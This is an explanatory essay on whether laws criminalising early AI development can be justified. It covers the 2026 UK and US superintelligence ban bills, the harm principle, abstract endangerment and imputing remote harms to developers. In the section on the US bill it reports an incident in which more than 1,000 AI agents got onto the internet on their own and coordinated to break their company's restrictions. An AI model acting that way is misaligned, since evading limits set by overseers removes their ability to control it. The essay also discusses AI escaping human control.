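# Objections to making early AI development a crime: remote harm, preventive justice and vagueness

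## What would it mean to make early AI development a crime?

Superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities across most domains, does not yet exist. In September 2026, legislators in Britain and the United States proposed bills to ban it. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) linked both to a growing fear that powerful systems will escape human control. The bills would also send people to prison for early AI development, work that might lead to superintelligence but has not produced it. Examples are training runs (the long computations in which a model learns from data), gains in particular capabilities, and AI research done by AI systems.

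Most familiar crimes involve doing harm or trying to. Some firearms, terrorism and drink-driving offences apply before that point, and legal philosophers have long argued over how early criminal liability may fairly begin. A ban on steps towards a technology that does not exist is an unusually hard case, partly because the feared harm is so large and nobody can say with much confidence which steps lead to it.

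### The British and American bills

ControlAI, a non-profit group that campaigns over the risk of human extinction from superintelligent AI, wrote the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (the UK bill) with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. It published the bill on 7 September 2026, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026), and Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it in Parliament the next day as a private member's bill. Such bills come from individual legislators, usually without the government's backing. An earlier draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, seems to be a close guide to what Sobel introduced. Its central definition differs by a single word from the one in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, a report on the introduction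 by the law firm Pinsent Masons, though other clauses may have changed.

The draft would make it an offence to work intentionally on developing a superintelligent system, or to carry on work in reckless disregard of the risk of developing one. Deploying or operating such a system would be a separate offence. The draft would also restrict certain resources, capabilities and research aims, called precursors, because they may lead to superintelligence. Major suppliers of computing power would have to record who uses it. Developers would have to take prescribed precautions against improving four "precursor skills" in their models: cyberattack, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing high-risk technologies such as weapons. Automated AI research, in which AI systems do a substantial part of the research without a person approving each stage, would be a crime in itself. The maximum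 penalty would be life imprisonment. The government could inspect laboratories and suspend their work, and would have to seek an international agreement on a worldwide ban.

The bill is unlikely to pass. On the day Sobel presented it, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government would not support it but was exploring narrower measures against national security risks. Private members' bills rarely become law without government support, and legislators often use them to draw attention to an issue. Sobel belongs to a coalition of more than 125 parliamentarians who support ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI, but supporting that call commits them to less than voting for this bill would.

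Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (the US proposal) on 3 September. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Sanders and Casar first released a one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, and published the full text later that month.

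Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that a bill proposed by Sanders and Casar would ban building or deploying superintelligence. It would also immediately halt work on advanced AI systems, meaning those trained on 10²⁵ or more operations. (Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would reach that total in about twelve days.) Work could resume only when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place, and any company that wanted to build or sell such systems would then need a charter from the department. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar also highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to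 modify the system's own functions. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison.

The sponsors argued for the ban in the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, citing an incident that came to light in July 2026, in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. They also quoted past statements in which Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each committed to stop or pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards. On this view, the law would hold the companies to these commitments. Some of the people the ban would bind support it, including a researcher on OpenAI's safety systems and a Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the bill, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence,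 create Dept. of AI* (2026).

ABC News considered the proposal unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight of AI. The proposal had no bill number when Sanders and Casar unveiled it on 23 September. Bills that have not passed lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, so they would then have to introduce theirs again.

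### How early a crime can begin

Criminal lawyers divide most offences into two parts, the prohibited conduct and the mental element. The prohibited conduct is what a person must do or fail to do. The mental element is the state of mind that must go with it, usually intention, knowledge or recklessness. Recklessness means taking an unreasonable risk and, on the usual view, being aware of it. Someone who takes a stranger's umbrella believing it is their own has not committed theft, because they did what a thief does without the required state of mind.

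An offence is complete when all its elements are present. Some offences require a result, as murder requires a death, but others do not. A witness who lies under oath about something that matters to the case commits perjury even if nobody believes the lie.

A person is guilty of an attempt if they mean to commit an offence and get close to doing so. In England the Criminal Attempts Act 1981 requires an act that is "more than merely preparatory", and the courts have sometimes read those words strictly. In *R v Campbell* (1991), police arrested a man about a yard from the door of a post office he had planned to rob. He was carrying an imitation gun and a threatening note. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction for attempted robbery, largely because he had not yet gone in. The Model Penal Code, a template that many American states have drawn on, allows conviction somewhat earlier, after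 a "substantial step" towards the crime that strongly confirms the person's purpose.

Legislatures can criminalise conduct earlier than an attempt by creating a preparatory offence, which a person commits by getting ready for a later harmful act. The UK's Terrorism Act 2006 covers any conduct in preparation for an act of terrorism. Even buying a rucksack can be a serious crime under the Act, but only if the prosecution proves that the buyer intended to commit an act of terrorism or help someone else commit one.

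Endangerment offences need no harmful purpose. Some require proof that the defendant put somebody at risk, for example by dropping bricks from a bridge over a busy road. Others, called abstract endangerment offences, ban a generally dangerous type of conduct without requiring proof that the defendant put anyone at risk. Drink-driving is the standard example, since a driver over the limit is guilty even on an empty road.

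Supporters of the two bills fear mass death or the loss of human control over society. For a training run to lead to either, the run must succeed, the system must turn out to have the feared abilities, it must act against people (or someone must use it against them), and the safeguards must fail. A developer starting a training run is therefore much further from the harm than Campbell was from the post office counter. The developer may also intend no harm, which would rule out both an attempt and a preparatory offence on the terrorism model.

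The closest match is abstract endangerment. ControlAI's draft makes intentional development a crime whatever the developer hoped to achieve, and it expressly removes the defence that the work was for people's benefit. The prosecution would have to prove that the development was intentional, but not that the developer wished to hurt anyone. Sanders and Casar likewise penalise breaches of the bans and the pause, and mention no intention to harm.

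Early development can be a completed offence when it is measured against the ban itself rather than the catastrophe. Under the UK draft, a person commits the main offence by intentionally engaging in activities designed to develop superintelligence or to facilitate its development. A conviction would not require a working system or a finished training run. The ordinary English law of attempt would also apply. The American summary explicitly extends the penalties to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the prohibitions. A company that tried to start a forbidden training run but failed because the chips never arrived could therefore be guilty of attempting an offence that is itself several steps short of any harm.

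### The example lab

An imaginary company, the example lab, makes the reach of the bills easier to see. Its directors want to cure diseases and make money, and they have no wish to hurt anyone. Over a year or so they do four things:

1. The lab rents a large amount of compute, meaning time on the specialised chips that train AI models.
2. It trains a model that becomes much better at finding software flaws.
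3. It lets the model design and run its own training experiments.
4. It starts training a system that its directors hope will surpass people at everything.

Neither bill makes renting compute a crime in itself. ControlAI's draft puts the duties on the supplier. A supplier on the government's register would have to record who the lab was, how much compute it rented and, as far as the supplier knew, what for. Any supplier, registered or not, would have to report a suspicion that the lab was using the compute to commit an offence. In the United States, the rental would matter mainly as evidence. A lab that books enough chips for a run above 10²⁵ operations while the pause is in force may appear to be attempting to break it.

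The lab could already be guilty of the main offence in the UK draft for its work on the flaw-finding model. The draft treats any activity designed to produce a material improvement in a precursor skill as designed to facilitate superintelligence, and cyberattack is one of those skills. It would not matter that the lab only wanted to help its customers patch their software. The lab could argue that a model that only reports flaws to an engineer lacks the skill, because the draft defines it as gaining unauthorised access to systems independently. If the lab did not expect the improvement, it could still be charged with recklessness or with failing to take the prescribed precautions.

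Under the American proposal, training a model with 10²⁵ or more operations during the pause would be illegal whatever the model was good at. The answer is less certain for smaller training runs, because hacking is not among the precursor characteristics that Roll Call listed, but Sanders and Casar include unauthorised cyberattacks among the dangerous capabilities whose removal the new agency would supervise.

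Handing the experiments over to the model is automated AI research, which the UK draft bans outright, with the same penalties as developing superintelligence. But if a member of staff specifies or approves the model's aims, designs and methods before each material stage, the model does not act with "material autonomy" and the lab stays within the law. Two labs could therefore run identical experiments, and only the one whose staff skipped this step would be committing a crime.

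Under the US proposal, the relevant trait is a system's ability to modify its own functions, but accounts differ on what follows from it. Roll Call reported a ban on systems with that trait, whereas Stan described it as a warning sign to watch for. A ban would make the lab's model illegal, while a warning sign might only bring closer supervision. It is also arguable whether a model that trains other models is modifying its own functions.

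Both bills are mainly about the last step, but nothing superintelligent exists when the lab takes it. The lab has started a computation that may run for months and may not produce what anyone hoped for. The directors' hope of surpassing people at everything fits the American definition almost exactly. It fits the British definition less well, because that one depends on a system's power to overcome the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services and the police, and the directors might sincerely say that they were designing no such system.

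### The objections and the main reply

*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that the US proposal would punish present developers for what later systems might do, and that by the sponsors' own account AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The article mixes several distinct objections, and some could be right even if others are wrong.

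One objection is that the state may coerce people only to prevent harm to others (the harm principle), and the example lab's work threatens at most a remote harm, which would occur only if further events or choices followed. Fair imputation requires that a later harm be justly attributable to the person punished for the earlier act, but a catastrophe might result far more from what other people did afterwards than from anything the lab did. An objection about culpability is that directors who mean no harm and could still stop have not yet done anything that deserves a criminal conviction. Critics of overcriminalization (more crimes, broader crimes or heavier punishments than the state can justify) object that offences this wide would catch a lot of useful and harmless work. The last objection is that nobody can tell in advance what counts as a step towards superintelligence. If so, the offence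 would violate the legality principle, which allows punishment only under a law that was clear and in force at the time. In the United States, it would also violate the void-for-vagueness doctrine, under which courts strike down criminal laws too unclear to give fair warning or to limit enforcement.

The main reply comes from preventive justice, a term for both the use of coercive law to avert future harm and the study of the limits on that use. The argument is that if the harm would be catastrophic and irreversible, a law that applies only after the harm protects nobody, so the state has to step in, as Sobel puts it, "while we still have time to act".

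## Can the state punish conduct that has harmed no one yet?

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill set out the harm principle in *On Liberty* (1859). It allows society to coerce an adult only to prevent harm to others, not for the adult's own good or because the neighbours disapprove. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg wrote the standard modern version in *Harm to Others* (1984). He argues that preventing harm to others is always a good reason for a criminal law, provided that nothing else would work as well without greater drawbacks. Unlike Mill, he thinks there can be other good reasons too.

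It is hard to say whether this principle favours the two bills. The example lab has harmed nobody when it starts its final training run, which seems to count against punishing it, but the sponsors want to prevent harm to others, the one purpose Mill allowed. Duff and Marshall (2015), in *‘Abstract Endangerment’, Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation*, trace this kind of difficulty to Mill, Feinberg and many later writers, who ran two principles together. Under the Harmful Conduct Principle, the state has good reason to criminalise a type of conduct if that conduct wrongfully causes harm to others or creates a danger of it. Under the Harm Prevention Principle, it has good reason to do so if criminalising the conduct would efficiently prevent harm to others.

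The Harmful Conduct Principle is about what the offender did, and the Harm Prevention Principle is about what the law would achieve. Mill moved from the second to the first within a paragraph. He said that the purpose of coercion must be to prevent harm, then added that the conduct itself must be "calculated to produce evil to some one else". Both principles concern only what counts as a good reason to create an offence. A legislature might have such a reason and still be wrong to act on it, because the offence would restrict liberty too much, say, or because some other measure would work better.

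If criminal law deters people at all, banning wrongfully harmful conduct will prevent some harm. But a ban can also prevent harm by covering harmless conduct.

### The driver who knows he is safe

Two drink-driving offences in English law show the difference. One is driving while unfit through drink. An unfit driver is more likely to hurt somebody, so this offence satisfies the Harmful Conduct Principle even when nobody is hurt. The other is driving with more than a set amount of alcohol in the breath, blood or urine, whatever its effect on the driver.

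Many drivers over the limit are impaired. Others are not but don't know it, so they are gambling with other people's lives. Duff and Marshall point out that a few drivers know that this much alcohol does not impair them, perhaps because they have taken tests. These drivers neither create an unreasonable risk nor gamble on creating one.

The Harmful Conduct Principle gives no reason to punish this driver. A legislature that followed it strictly would have to allow him an acquittal if he proved in court that he was fit to drive. The Harm Prevention Principle supports punishing him. Prosecutors can prove a breach of a fixed limit much more easily than they can prove impairment, so the limit probably deters dangerous driving better. If the law made an exception for people who were sure of themselves, drivers who overestimate their fitness would rely on it. On this view, convicting the occasional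 safe driver is justified because the limit reduces deaths.

The two principles therefore give different results for conduct that is harmless in the particular case but of a type that is often dangerous. The bills could cover a lot of such conduct. The example lab's flaw-finding model, for instance, may lead only to patched software.

### Danger without injury

Even the Harmful Conduct Principle does not require the state to wait until somebody gets hurt. A driver who takes a blind corner on the wrong side of the road and just misses an oncoming car has put somebody in danger. If the road happens to be empty, the driver has endangered nobody but still took the risk of doing so, and that is dangerous driving too.

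German lawyers call a near miss concrete endangerment and drunk driving on an empty road abstract endangerment. Under section 316 of the German Criminal Code, driving when drink or drugs have left the driver unable to do so safely carries a maximum of one year in prison. Section 315c raises the maximum to five years if this endangers someone's life or limb, or valuable property.

Duff and Marshall find the term "abstract endangerment" unhelpful because lawyers apply it both to a driver who takes a corner dangerously when no one happens to be there and to a driver who is over the limit but knows he is driving safely. The second driver took no unreasonable risk, and calling his conduct endangerment hides the fact that the state is punishing him anyway. This matters for AI because a developer might resemble either driver.

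### Could existing law already reach the example lab?

If early AI development is dangerous in the same way as the blind corner, a new crime might be unnecessary. Section 211.2 of the Model Penal Code defines a general offence of reckless endangerment as recklessly doing something that "places or may place another person in danger of death or serious bodily injury". The words "may place" cover the case where the road is empty. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Recklessly endangering another person* has the same wording. New York's basic version, in Public.Law's *N.Y. Penal Law Section 120.20*, is narrower because the conduct must create "a substantial risk" of serious physical injury.

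Reckless endangerment would suit a prosecutor worried about what other people might do with the lab's models. Moriarty considers it for cases in which one person's conduct leads to harm through someone else's recklessness or negligence. Complicity law does not cover these cases because it requires an intention to help. Courts also tend to treat the later person's act as breaking the chain of causation between the first person's conduct and the harm. Reckless endangerment avoids both problems because the crime is complete once the danger exists.

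Proving recklessness would be much harder. Under the Code's definition, a person must consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and the disregard must be a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation. *Prohibited Risks and Culpable Disregard or Inattentiveness* (Robinson, 2003) examines this definition in detail.

Renting chips would not come close to meeting this test. Training the flaw-finding model might endanger computer systems, but the offence requires a danger of death or serious injury. The final training run is the most likely to qualify. Its directors could hardly claim they had never heard that superintelligence might be dangerous, so a jury could well find that they were aware of a risk. The defence would then call experts who thought the risk tiny, argue that possible cures for diseases justified it, and point out that rival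 companies were doing the same. The prosecution would have to overcome all of these arguments beyond reasonable doubt.

Robinson objects more generally that offences of this type never specify in advance which risks are forbidden. Anyone who builds a factory or drives to the theatre creates some risk to others, and the law tolerates it. A jury in a recklessness case decides only whether this defendant was culpable, given what the defendant knew. If it acquits, nobody can tell whether the risk was acceptable or the defendant wasn't blameworthy enough to convict. A lab that wanted to stay within the law would learn very little from such an acquittal.

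*The AI x-risk lawsuit waiting to happen*, a blog post by a writer who is not a lawyer, is more hopeful about using existing law. It compares AI companies to a builder who uses poor materials for a bridge, and argues that a case against them could succeed if people widely knew and accepted the facts about the risk. But the writer concedes that American law tends not to act on speculation about what might kill people, and mostly aims to stop people repeating conduct that has already killed. The post's example of a live case also concerns deaths that had already happened. Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI because someone had used ChatGPT to help plot a shooting that killed two people at Florida State University.

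A conviction for the final training run therefore looks unlikely under present American law, and the punishment might be light. In Pennsylvania, reckless endangerment is a second-degree misdemeanour with a maximum of two years in prison. England has no general offence of this kind. The nearest equivalent is probably public nuisance, which since 2022 has covered acts that create a risk of serious harm to the public.

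ControlAI's draft would make the prosecutor's job much easier. On a charge of reckless development, the court would presume a substantial risk whenever the work had materially improved a precursor skill. The draft does not specify whether the developer could rebut that presumption. In an ordinary endangerment trial, the two sides would dispute the size of the risk.

### Regulating first and punishing the breach

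The Harm Prevention Principle, taken alone, would justify too many criminal laws. Almost any activity occasionally leads to harm, so a legislature could nearly always find some harm that a ban would prevent. A criminal conviction is also a form of public blame, which nobody should receive for conduct that was not wrong. Duff and Marshall respond by adding a stage before criminalisation. Since Mill was writing about all coercion, not only punishment, they treat the principle as a test of when the state may regulate.

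Suppose the state wants fewer deaths on the roads. It could urge everyone to drive carefully, but careless drivers would ignore the advice and careful ones would not know how much they could safely drink. It could publish recommended limits, but drivers tend to overrate their own skill. So it makes the limits binding. The rule is over-inclusive because it also forbids some safe driving. That is tolerable at this stage, since the state does not accuse anyone of anything by making a regulation, and the burden on safe drivers is fairly light.

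Duff and Marshall argue that citizens have a duty to obey a rule if it is a sensible way to prevent harm and its burdens are reasonable. The safe driver has this duty too. He must obey because the rule has to bind everyone if it is to restrain dangerous drivers, not because he needs it to drive safely. If he breaks it, he wrongs his fellow citizens, and the state has good reason to punish that wrong. His offense is breaking the rule, not endangering anyone, so evidence that he was safe does not clear him. For the same reason, a judge should not sentence him as an impaired driver unless the prosecution proves that he was impaired.

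There is a good case for regulating AI before anything goes wrong. Ramakrishnan, writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, notes that society relies on developers to discover and explain the "novel and poorly understood" risks of the most advanced systems. The threat of lawsuits after an accident gives developers a reason not to look for these risks, or not to tell anyone what they find. Rules set in advance could require them to investigate the risks and report them.

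Sanders and Casar's plan roughly follows this route, first imposing a pause and then imprisoning anyone who breaks it. Duff and Marshall's idea of regulation includes outright prohibition, so a pause qualifies. But a pause is far more burdensome than a speed limit, because an AI company would have to stop its main work until the government had set up a department.

The British draft's lesser offence of failing to take prescribed precautions, such as filtering dangerous material out of training data, is the closest match to a traffic regulation. It comes about as near to a well-made safety regulation as one could ask of a statute on this subject. Ministers would have to tell Parliament which threat each precaution addressed and explain why they thought the precautions went no further than necessary. They would also have to keep the burden on each developer proportionate to the risk. A developer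 who failed to take the precautions without a reasonable excuse would face a fine.

But if the same breach was materially connected with the risk of developing superintelligence, it would be enough to establish reckless disregard, unless there was evidence to the contrary. Reckless disregard is the mental element of an offence that carries life imprisonment.

### Should a court punish a harmless breach?

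Duff had earlier given a different reason for punishing people who safely break over-inclusive rules, which was that they show a kind of civic arrogance. Such a person might know that his conduct is safe, but he does not know that he knows it, and he claims a right to decide for himself where none of us should trust our own judgment. Ferzan (2013), in *Prevention, Wrongdoing, and the Harm Principle's Breaking Point*, replies that people sometimes do know, which Duff himself had conceded by 2007. A driver waiting at a red light at noon may be able to see for miles in every direction that nobody is coming. And even if the driver is arrogant, the prosecutor has charged him with running a red light, and it is unclear why arrogance should make him guilty of that.

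The argument from regulation, which came two years after Ferzan's article, largely answers that last question. Under it, the offence is the breach itself, which the driver certainly committed. Some of her other objections are harder to dismiss. Legislators may be unable to write a rule that fits every case, but that only explains why the rule is broad, not why a court should punish someone everyone in court agrees was safe. As Ferzan observes, we could also catch more guilty people by lowering the burden of proof, but we don't think that entitles us to punish the innocent.

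She also asks what punishment would be proportionate. She tentatively suggests that a safe driver might deserve punishment if his breach weakened the rule for everyone, as it might if he drove past other cars at 100 miles an hour. The driver who crosses an empty junction does not weaken the rule. Even the fast driver would deserve punishment only for weakening the rule, which is a different wrong from driving dangerously.

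The dispute matters less when penalties are small. If Ferzan is right, a modest fine for harmlessly breaking a sensible rule does the safe driver only a slight injustice. But the maximum penalty in the British draft is life imprisonment, which is plainly too severe if the developer's only wrong was to disobey a regulation. To justify that penalty, the draft's supporters have to show that the work was wrongfully dangerous in itself. That brings them back to the Harmful Conduct Principle, which the appeal to regulation was supposed to avoid.

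### When the lab followed a voluntary safety code

Section 7(3) of the draft raises this dispute. It applies only to the intentional form of the main offence. Under it, a defendant cannot avoid conviction by showing that the work followed codes of practice, self-regulatory commitments or other arrangements that no law required, even if their stated purpose was to limit the risk.

Suppose the example lab trained its flaw-finding model under a strict industry code, on machines cut off from the internet, with outside experts testing each version. If the prosecution proved the intentional offence, none of this would be a defence, though the judge would have to consider it at sentencing. On a recklessness charge, the court would have to consider extra precautions before deciding guilt, but only those meant to prevent superintelligence from arising. Removing hacking material from the training data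 would count, but building a secure facility to contain a finished superintelligence would not.

The argument from regulation supports section 7(3) fairly well. Following a voluntary code is like testing your own tolerance for alcohol at home. If courts accepted such self-testing, each company would in effect set its own limit, and a company with billions at stake is unlikely to set a strict one. Duff and Marshall discuss an exemption for expert drivers, but the state would grant it after an official test. The charters that the new American department would issue are comparable, at least for systems short of superintelligence. The British draft has no such exemption from the main offence.

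On Ferzan's view, it would be wrong to convict a lab if the prosecution accepted that its safeguards had worked and nobody had ever been at risk. She might make an exception if the breach encouraged rivals to ignore the ban too, which seems quite likely in such a competitive industry. But encouraging rivals to break a rule is a different crime from developing superintelligence and should not carry the same sentence.

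### Can a developer know that the work is safe?

The driver who knows he is safe has evidence, because he has taken a test or can see that the road is empty. Nobody has built a superintelligent system, so nobody has been able to test whether one would stay under control. Pinsent Masons reported that Sobel, introducing the bill, told Parliament that "no company, government or individual" knows how to keep such a system under control. Officials have been more cautious. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer of December 2025, Narayan, the minister responding for the British government, described "considerable debate and uncertainty" about superintelligence but said that the possibility of its development must be taken seriously. The head of MI5, quoted by the House of Lords Library, warned of hype but called it reckless to ignore AI's potential to cause harm.

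Opinion is so divided that a director who feels certain the final training run is safe does not know that it is. If the director turns out to be right, it will have been a lucky guess. Duff's remark about not knowing that you know fits this director far better than it fits a driver at an empty junction. Ferzan's counterexamples all involve people who can check whether what they are doing is safe, but nobody can check a superintelligence in advance.

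The director may not be like the driver on the blind corner. We know that cars come round corners, and roughly how often, but experts disagree about the risk the director is taking. If such disagreement were enough to make conduct dangerous, many new technologies would have been criminal when they first appeared. Duff and Marshall call conduct dangerous only if it creates a risk that is normally unreasonable to take. Expert disagreement does not settle whether the director's risk is of that kind, which depends partly on how one weighs the gravity of a catastrophe against its probability.

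In the earlier steps, by contrast, the lab can test its flaw-finding model thoroughly and compare it with similar models already in use. It could be about as sure as engineers ever are that this model will not escape human control. The step of letting the model choose the next experiments is less clear, because the lab then knows less about what it is making. So section 7(3) is easy to defend when the lab sets out to build a system that surpasses people at everything, and much harder to defend when it trains a model to find software flaws. The draft would treat both as the same offence, with the same maximum sentence.

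### Does the harm principle still rule anything out?

In *The Collapse of the Harm Principle* (1999), the American legal scholar Bernard Harcourt argued that claims of harm had become so common that the principle no longer excluded much. People who wanted to ban something because they thought it immoral had begun to argue that it was harmful. When both sides of a dispute can point to a harm, the principle gives no way to tell which harm matters more. Ferzan, who quotes Harcourt, thinks that the fear of future harm has since stretched the principle further, because so many acts could eventually lead to harm.

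Arguments about AI fit Harcourt's description well. Supporters of the bills say superintelligence could kill everyone. The example lab's directors can answer that if the state stops them, people will die of diseases their work would have cured. Both are claims about harm to others, and a legislature cannot use Mill's principle to compare them.

Harcourt's charge is a stronger objection to the Harm Prevention Principle than to the Harmful Conduct Principle. A legislature can easily argue that restricting the rental of chips would prevent harm. It would have a much harder time showing that a company that rents some chips has done something wrongfully dangerous, mainly because it would have to show that the conduct was wrongful. Von Hirsch (2014) also relies on the idea of wrongfulness in replying to Harcourt in *Harm and Wrongdoing in Criminalisation Theory*. He argues that Harcourt overlooked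 a way to limit the principle, which is to let the state rely on a distant harm only if it can fairly impute that harm to the person it wants to punish.

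## When is it fair to hold a developer responsible for a distant catastrophe?

Von Hirsch first set out this limit in *Extending the Harm Principle* (1996), an essay on what he called remote harms. He later developed it with another legal philosopher, Andrew Simester, in *Crimes, Harms, and Wrongs* (2011). They hold that the state should criminalise conduct only if it is both wrongful and harmful. They count conduct as harmful if it may lead to harm, even when the harm depends on someone else's choice. The main limit is therefore wrongfulness. The further a harm lies from what a person did, the harder it is to say why the conduct was wrong.

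They require the harm itself to be something the state would be entitled to punish a person for causing directly. As Ferzan recounts in her review of the book, they therefore reject the argument that drug use should be a crime because it undermines the work ethic. Laziness is not a crime, so leading people into it should not be one either. The catastrophe that the two bills are meant to prevent clearly meets this requirement, but it is much less clear that the example lab should be held responsible for it.

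### Why weighing harms is not enough

One could try to settle the matter by weighing costs and benefits. Simester and von Hirsch describe a procedure of this kind, which they call the Standard Harms Analysis:

1. Consider how grave the eventual harm would be and how likely it is. The graver and likelier the harm, the stronger the case for a crime.
2. Weigh against this the social value of the conduct and the loss of liberty that a ban would involve.
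3. Reject the crime if it would breach certain side-constraints, such as rights to privacy or free expression.

The side-constraints would matter if a law stopped the lab's researchers from publishing their methods. They have little bearing on a ban on training runs, so the result there depends on the weighing. Suppose that renting a large block of chips raised the chance of a catastrophe that killed all eight billion people by one in a million. The expected toll would be 8,000 deaths, which seems to outweigh anybody's interest in renting chips. If the increase were one in a trillion, the expected toll would be less than a hundredth of a death. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, and the directors could also count the lives their cures might save as a reason against the ban.

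*Prohibiting Remote Harms* (Ten Voorde, 2014) asks whether a severe enough harm could justify a ban that greatly restricts liberty, and finds that the analysis gives no answer. Simester and von Hirsch similarly object that the procedure treats liberty as only one weight among others and does not fix how heavy it should be. They think people have a right to be treated as separate individuals, each responsible for the consequences of their own actions. The probability that someone's conduct will lead to harm is therefore not enough to justify punishing them. The state must also be able to impute the harm to them, a requirement of principle that a large enough harm does not simply outweigh.

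### What makes a harm yours to answer for

Ferzan compares imputation to Duff's idea of prospective responsibility, which concerns the things it is a person's business to look out for. Ten Voorde writes that Simester and von Hirsch trace imputation to two kinds of duty, those that come with a particular role or situation and those everyone has as a citizen. They say little about the content of either.

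An AI developer's role surely carries some duties of this kind. Someone who trains the most advanced models has more reason to think about what those models might do than someone who uses them to write emails, just as a chemical plant's operator has special duties to the town downwind. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have accepted such a duty when they made commitments to stop or pause. But duties can widen the criminal law as easily as they can restrain it. Ten Voorde observes that as private rules and guidelines become more elaborate, an offence that relies on them can cover more conduct. A company might then decide that it is more prudent not to write a safety policy.

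When the harm would come through another person's wrongdoing, Simester and von Hirsch look for "normative involvement" in that person's choice. Urging someone to commit a crime or advising them how to commit it counts, but doing something that others may copy does not. For products, they propose a core-function test. A military flamethrower is made for burning people and things, so someone who supplies one in effect endorses that use. A car has ordinary uses, so the dealer who sells it has no such involvement in the buyer's later bank robbery. In borderline cases, they would have the legislature require proof that the supplier intended the product for criminal use.

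In *Harm and Wrongdoing in Criminalisation Theory*, von Hirsch says that a person can be responsible for a later harm without intending it or even being aware of it. Responsibility depends on how far the conduct itself lends support to the harmful choice. He contrasts this with Feinberg's treatment of violent fiction that leads to real violence. Feinberg would allow liability if the author intended the violence or contributed to it recklessly or negligently, but he doesn't separately explain when the violence is the author's responsibility.

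### Users, rivals and thieves

Suppose a customer of the example lab uses the flaw-finding model to shut down a hospital. The lab supplied the model for patching software, and the customer made a free and informed choice to attack. This makes the case for holding the lab responsible much weaker. The answer would change if the lab had advertised the model to criminals or helped the customer choose a target.

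The case against the lab is weaker still when a rival sees its success and trains a larger system, since the rival is only imitating it. Publishing the training recipe is closer to giving advice. But the rival may mean no more harm than the lab does, and it is odd to accuse the lab of involvement in a wrong that nobody has chosen to commit. A ban would partly change that, because the rival's project would itself be an offence.

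A thief might also steal the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, which anyone with suitable computers can run. Duff and Marshall discuss a close parallel, a gun left with its ammunition in a parked car. On a strict view of imputation, the owner is responsible for a later shooting only if he left the gun there to help or encourage the thief. Duff and Marshall are attracted to a more demanding view, on which citizens have some duty to consider how their conduct might make it easier for others to do harm. People will disagree about how far this duty goes, so a sensible legislature makes specific rules about who may have a gun and how to store it. The same approach would suit model weights, and a lab that broke a storage rule would be guilty of poor security rather than of whatever the thief did.

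If the later choice is the lab's own, such as whether to release a model it knows to be unsafe, no other person's responsibility weakens the case for holding the lab responsible. But the lab can still decide not to release the model.

### When the system itself does the harm

The supporters of the two bills worry more about the AI system itself than about thieves. Pinsent Masons quoted Sobel describing superintelligence as "an entity in its own right" and a rogue power "under no one's command". Taken literally, this description might seem to help the lab, because the harm would come from another agent's free act.

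An AI system's own choices do little to relieve its developer of responsibility. A later person's choice relieves an earlier person because the later one is answerable for it, and nobody can prosecute a computer program. Duff and Marshall make a similar point about the gun in the car. If a young child takes it, the owner cannot so readily shift responsibility to the child. They also define a direct harm as one that follows without further human actions or unforeseeable events. A superintelligent system's actions are not human actions, and after so many public warnings its developer could hardly call them unforeseeable. By that definition, a catastrophe caused by the system itself might be a direct harm of switching it on rather than a remote one.

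Even if an AI system were a fully responsible agent, its developer would have more to answer for than the parents of an adult criminal. Parents are not guilty of their grown children's crimes, and someone might compare the developer to them. But a lab tries to choose its system's abilities and aims in training, while parents do not get to choose a child's.

The worst outcome is therefore also the easiest to impute to a developer, but only to the lab that makes the system, and only at the point when it does so. A lab that rents chips or improves a hacking model has not built anything that could act alone on that scale. That lab or others would have to make several further decisions first.

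### Does a superintelligence have a legitimate use?

A general-purpose model easily passes the core-function test, because people use such models mainly to write, to program and to look things up. Some will use them for fraud, but the developer is no more to blame for that than a car dealer is for a buyer's getaway. The flaw-finding model is a borderline case, like a set of lockpicks, because the ability that lets an engineer find and repair a weakness also lets an attacker exploit it. Simester and von Hirsch would want proof of criminal intent here, which ControlAI's draft does not require.

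The project to surpass people at everything is harder to classify. Both bills define their target by what it could do, whereas a product's core function is what people make it for. A car can run people over, but that is not its function. Half of Sanders and Casar's definition, a system that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, describes something with many good uses. The other half, a system with sufficient capabilities to carry out the disempowerment of humanity, sounds more like a weapon, but it still describes a capacity, and the example lab's directors want the system for medicine.

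Supporters of a ban could reply that the test assumes somebody controls the product, as an owner controls where a flamethrower is pointed. If nobody can control a superintelligence, as Sobel told Parliament, then nobody can keep it to its legitimate uses, and the directors' hopes for it are irrelevant. This is a good reply, but supporters who make it abandon normative involvement as the reason for blaming the lab. They now blame the lab because it is itself about to do something dangerous, like a laboratory breeding a virus it cannot contain, and not because it supports someone else's bad choice.

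### Small contributions by many labs

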